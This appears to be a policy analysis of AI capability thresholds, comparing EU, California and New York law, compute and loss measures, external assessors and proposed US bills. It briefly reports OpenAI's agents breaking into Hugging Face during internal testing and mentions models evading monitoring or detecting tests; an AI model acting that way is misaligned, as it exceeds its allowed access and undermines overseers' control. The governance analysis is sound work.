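In February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI slowed work on its strongest model and said publicly that a threshold was one of the reasons. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down on its own. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from its new security rules but still gave Astra its highest rating, which is some evidence against the claim that burdensome requirements stop companies from declaring that a model has crossed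 a threshold.

But the slowdown lasted only weeks and never covered all of OpenAI's work on Astra. OpenAI also knew roughly what it had to build, including better isolation and wider monitoring, and could expect to resume once it had done so. Anthropic was worried about a threshold that would require safeguards nobody knows how to build, so a pause there would have no foreseeable end.

So far, no company has publicly had to keep a finished model off the market because it could not make the model safe. Anthropic had its filters ready when it released Opus 4. OpenAI activated its biology safeguards along with its first High rating, and it declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it judged the model safe enough to release. The thresholds did change how companies protected their models and who could use them.

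## Thresholds in law and who decides they are met

In September 2026, OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the company could safely release it. No law required a regulator to confirm either decision. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but none specifies a dangerous capability at which a developer must stop. Their numerical thresholds concern training computation, revenue and the harm from an incident.

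### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users.

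The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale effect on such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, but doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. Capability thresholds come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that independent experts drafted in 2025. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. The tiers must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

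California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the National Law Review explains. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out their capability thresholds. They also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the law keeps these summaries out of public records.

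Under the California law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A blackout would probably not qualify, however large, if the model only advised a skilled team on attacking the power grid, because people would be directing the attack.

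New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
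| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the heaviest duties | $500 million |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Definition of severe harm | In words only | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Close to California's |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
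| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines differ far more than the thresholds. The EU could fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion as much as €300 million. California could fine the same developer at most $1 million for a single violation, which is less than many of the safeguards it might have skipped would cost.

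### Enforcing a company's own promise

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and they stop 97. California's attorney general could seek a fine. If a second developer promises "appropriate" filters and they stop only 80 of 100, the attorney general would find it much harder to prove a violation, even though that company has protected the public less. Such a law gives companies a reason to make vague promises unless a regulator can object to the wording itself. The EU's Code comes closer to allowing that because it requires measurable tiers.

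Companies can also change their promises. California requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, as long as it published its reasons, which it did.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may entrench the wrong practices but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 leaves the design of risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. What companies disclose can then inform stricter rules. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it depends on those checks, which California weakened before the bill passed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly,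 lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

Legislators have twice tried to set a threshold for harm themselves. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed the ban. Both bans would have applied regardless of what a company had promised, but someone would still have had to estimate the risk and decide whether it was unreasonable.

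*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the narrower law, SB 53, did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The likely reason is that the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

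### The case for counting compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before it starts. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but does useful work 40% of the time. The total is

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The model would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's, which it would reach after about 145 days. An auditor could check the figure against chip and electricity records without using the model.

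California has written these advantages into its rules for reviewing the threshold. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's technology department to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability threshold does not meet the first criterion, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained.

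Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would extend the count of computing power from single models to whole companies. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their measure includes the experiments behind a model, which a count of its training run leaves out. However, auditors would have to judge which experiments count as capabilities research, which is more subjective than counting chips.

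### What a compute threshold misses

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

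Those Claude models are not frontier models under California's definition, so the law does not require a transparency report for them. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and a reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded it. But a new company that matched the smaller Claude models with the same computation would fall outside the law altogether. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would cover all of these models except any that used less computation than that.

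The gap will widen as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps roughly tripling each year, as it has recently, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in 25 months. To keep covering models with that ability, California would have to cut its threshold by about two thirds every year. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department stopped taking public comments for its review on 1 June, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

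A lower threshold covers more companies. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed safety cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, or 100 times the cutoff. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison because they show many leading models within a factor of ten of the cutoff. The concern about cost remains, and California's revenue threshold addresses it by exempting small companies from most of the duties, even if their models are dangerous.

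Efficiency also makes compute harder to police. backslashN worries that many plans for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. In the example above, 20,000 chips took 145 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a dangerous model needed only 10<sup>25</sup>, 2,000 chips could train it in the same time, and inspectors would have to find many more sites.

These are good reasons not to treat a model below the threshold as safe, but weaker reasons to stop counting compute, because only compute lets a developer know before training that it will have to run tests. The EU combines a fairly low threshold with a regulator that can add capable models that fall below it, which is better than California's approach.

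### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan's post was a reply to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed that companies go beyond a shared measure and adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, sets out Kaplan's three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. A company could also change its training, at almost no cost, so that loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which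 Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Kaplan would keep loss and add three measurements: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry people, but they are harder to check. A developer can make the first two measurements only once it has a model to test, and the results could be distorted if the model picks up signs that it is being tested. The third requires working out what caused any acceleration. A law could use these measurements to set what a developer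 must do, while still using compute as the first filter.

### Who certifies that a model has crossed

Someone has to read the results and declare that a model has reached a threshold. The people who could do this differ in what information they can see, whom they answer to and what action they can take in response.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Power to stop a release |
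|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Full | None | The company decides | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies provide, sometimes without safeguards | Government body | Yes, in practice | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like employees' | Separate non-profit, but Anthropic grants the access | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Separate organisations, but OpenAI grants the access | Yes, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | No |
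| European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | Public regulator | Must keep a public list of models with systemic risk | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

A company's staff know the most about its models and have the strongest reason to find that a model is below a threshold. Government institutes have less reason to reach that finding, but they depend on companies for access, and their results may come late, as the British institute's results for Astra did.

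In autumn 2026, outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They see much of what employees see but are free to disagree with the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI described its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

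The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's main power is to publish, and Anthropic's redactions have already limited what it can show. Even so, METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic about a threshold, which would be hard for Anthropic to ignore and is more than outsiders could do a year earlier.

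Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the same date, they are to set up an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' findings, so a company could comply by hiring an auditor who reports after its next model is on sale.

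### What is only proposed

Britain wants countries to agree on principles first. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 statements do not bind members, so the compact would have legal force only where countries wrote it into their own laws.

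Chinese officials have approached the subject partly through emergency planning. In February 2025, the government revised its National Emergency Response Plan, which includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. Such planning matters when a threshold fails to prevent harm, but it does not determine when a developer must stop. The voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, comes closer to doing that. It recommends "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross.

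Three bills in the US Congress would take the final decision away from companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws, although the original July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

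The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what companies do. The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system like this, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough, so an inconclusive test would delay the release.

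The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

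The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" on companies. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a bound, CAISI would have to choose a measure of capabilities, and that choice could determine whether a company is found to have exceeded the bound. Pretraining loss, for example, probably overstates how much OpenAI's progress sped up in 2026.

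SAFE is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. For comparison, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about 18 months before the draft appeared.
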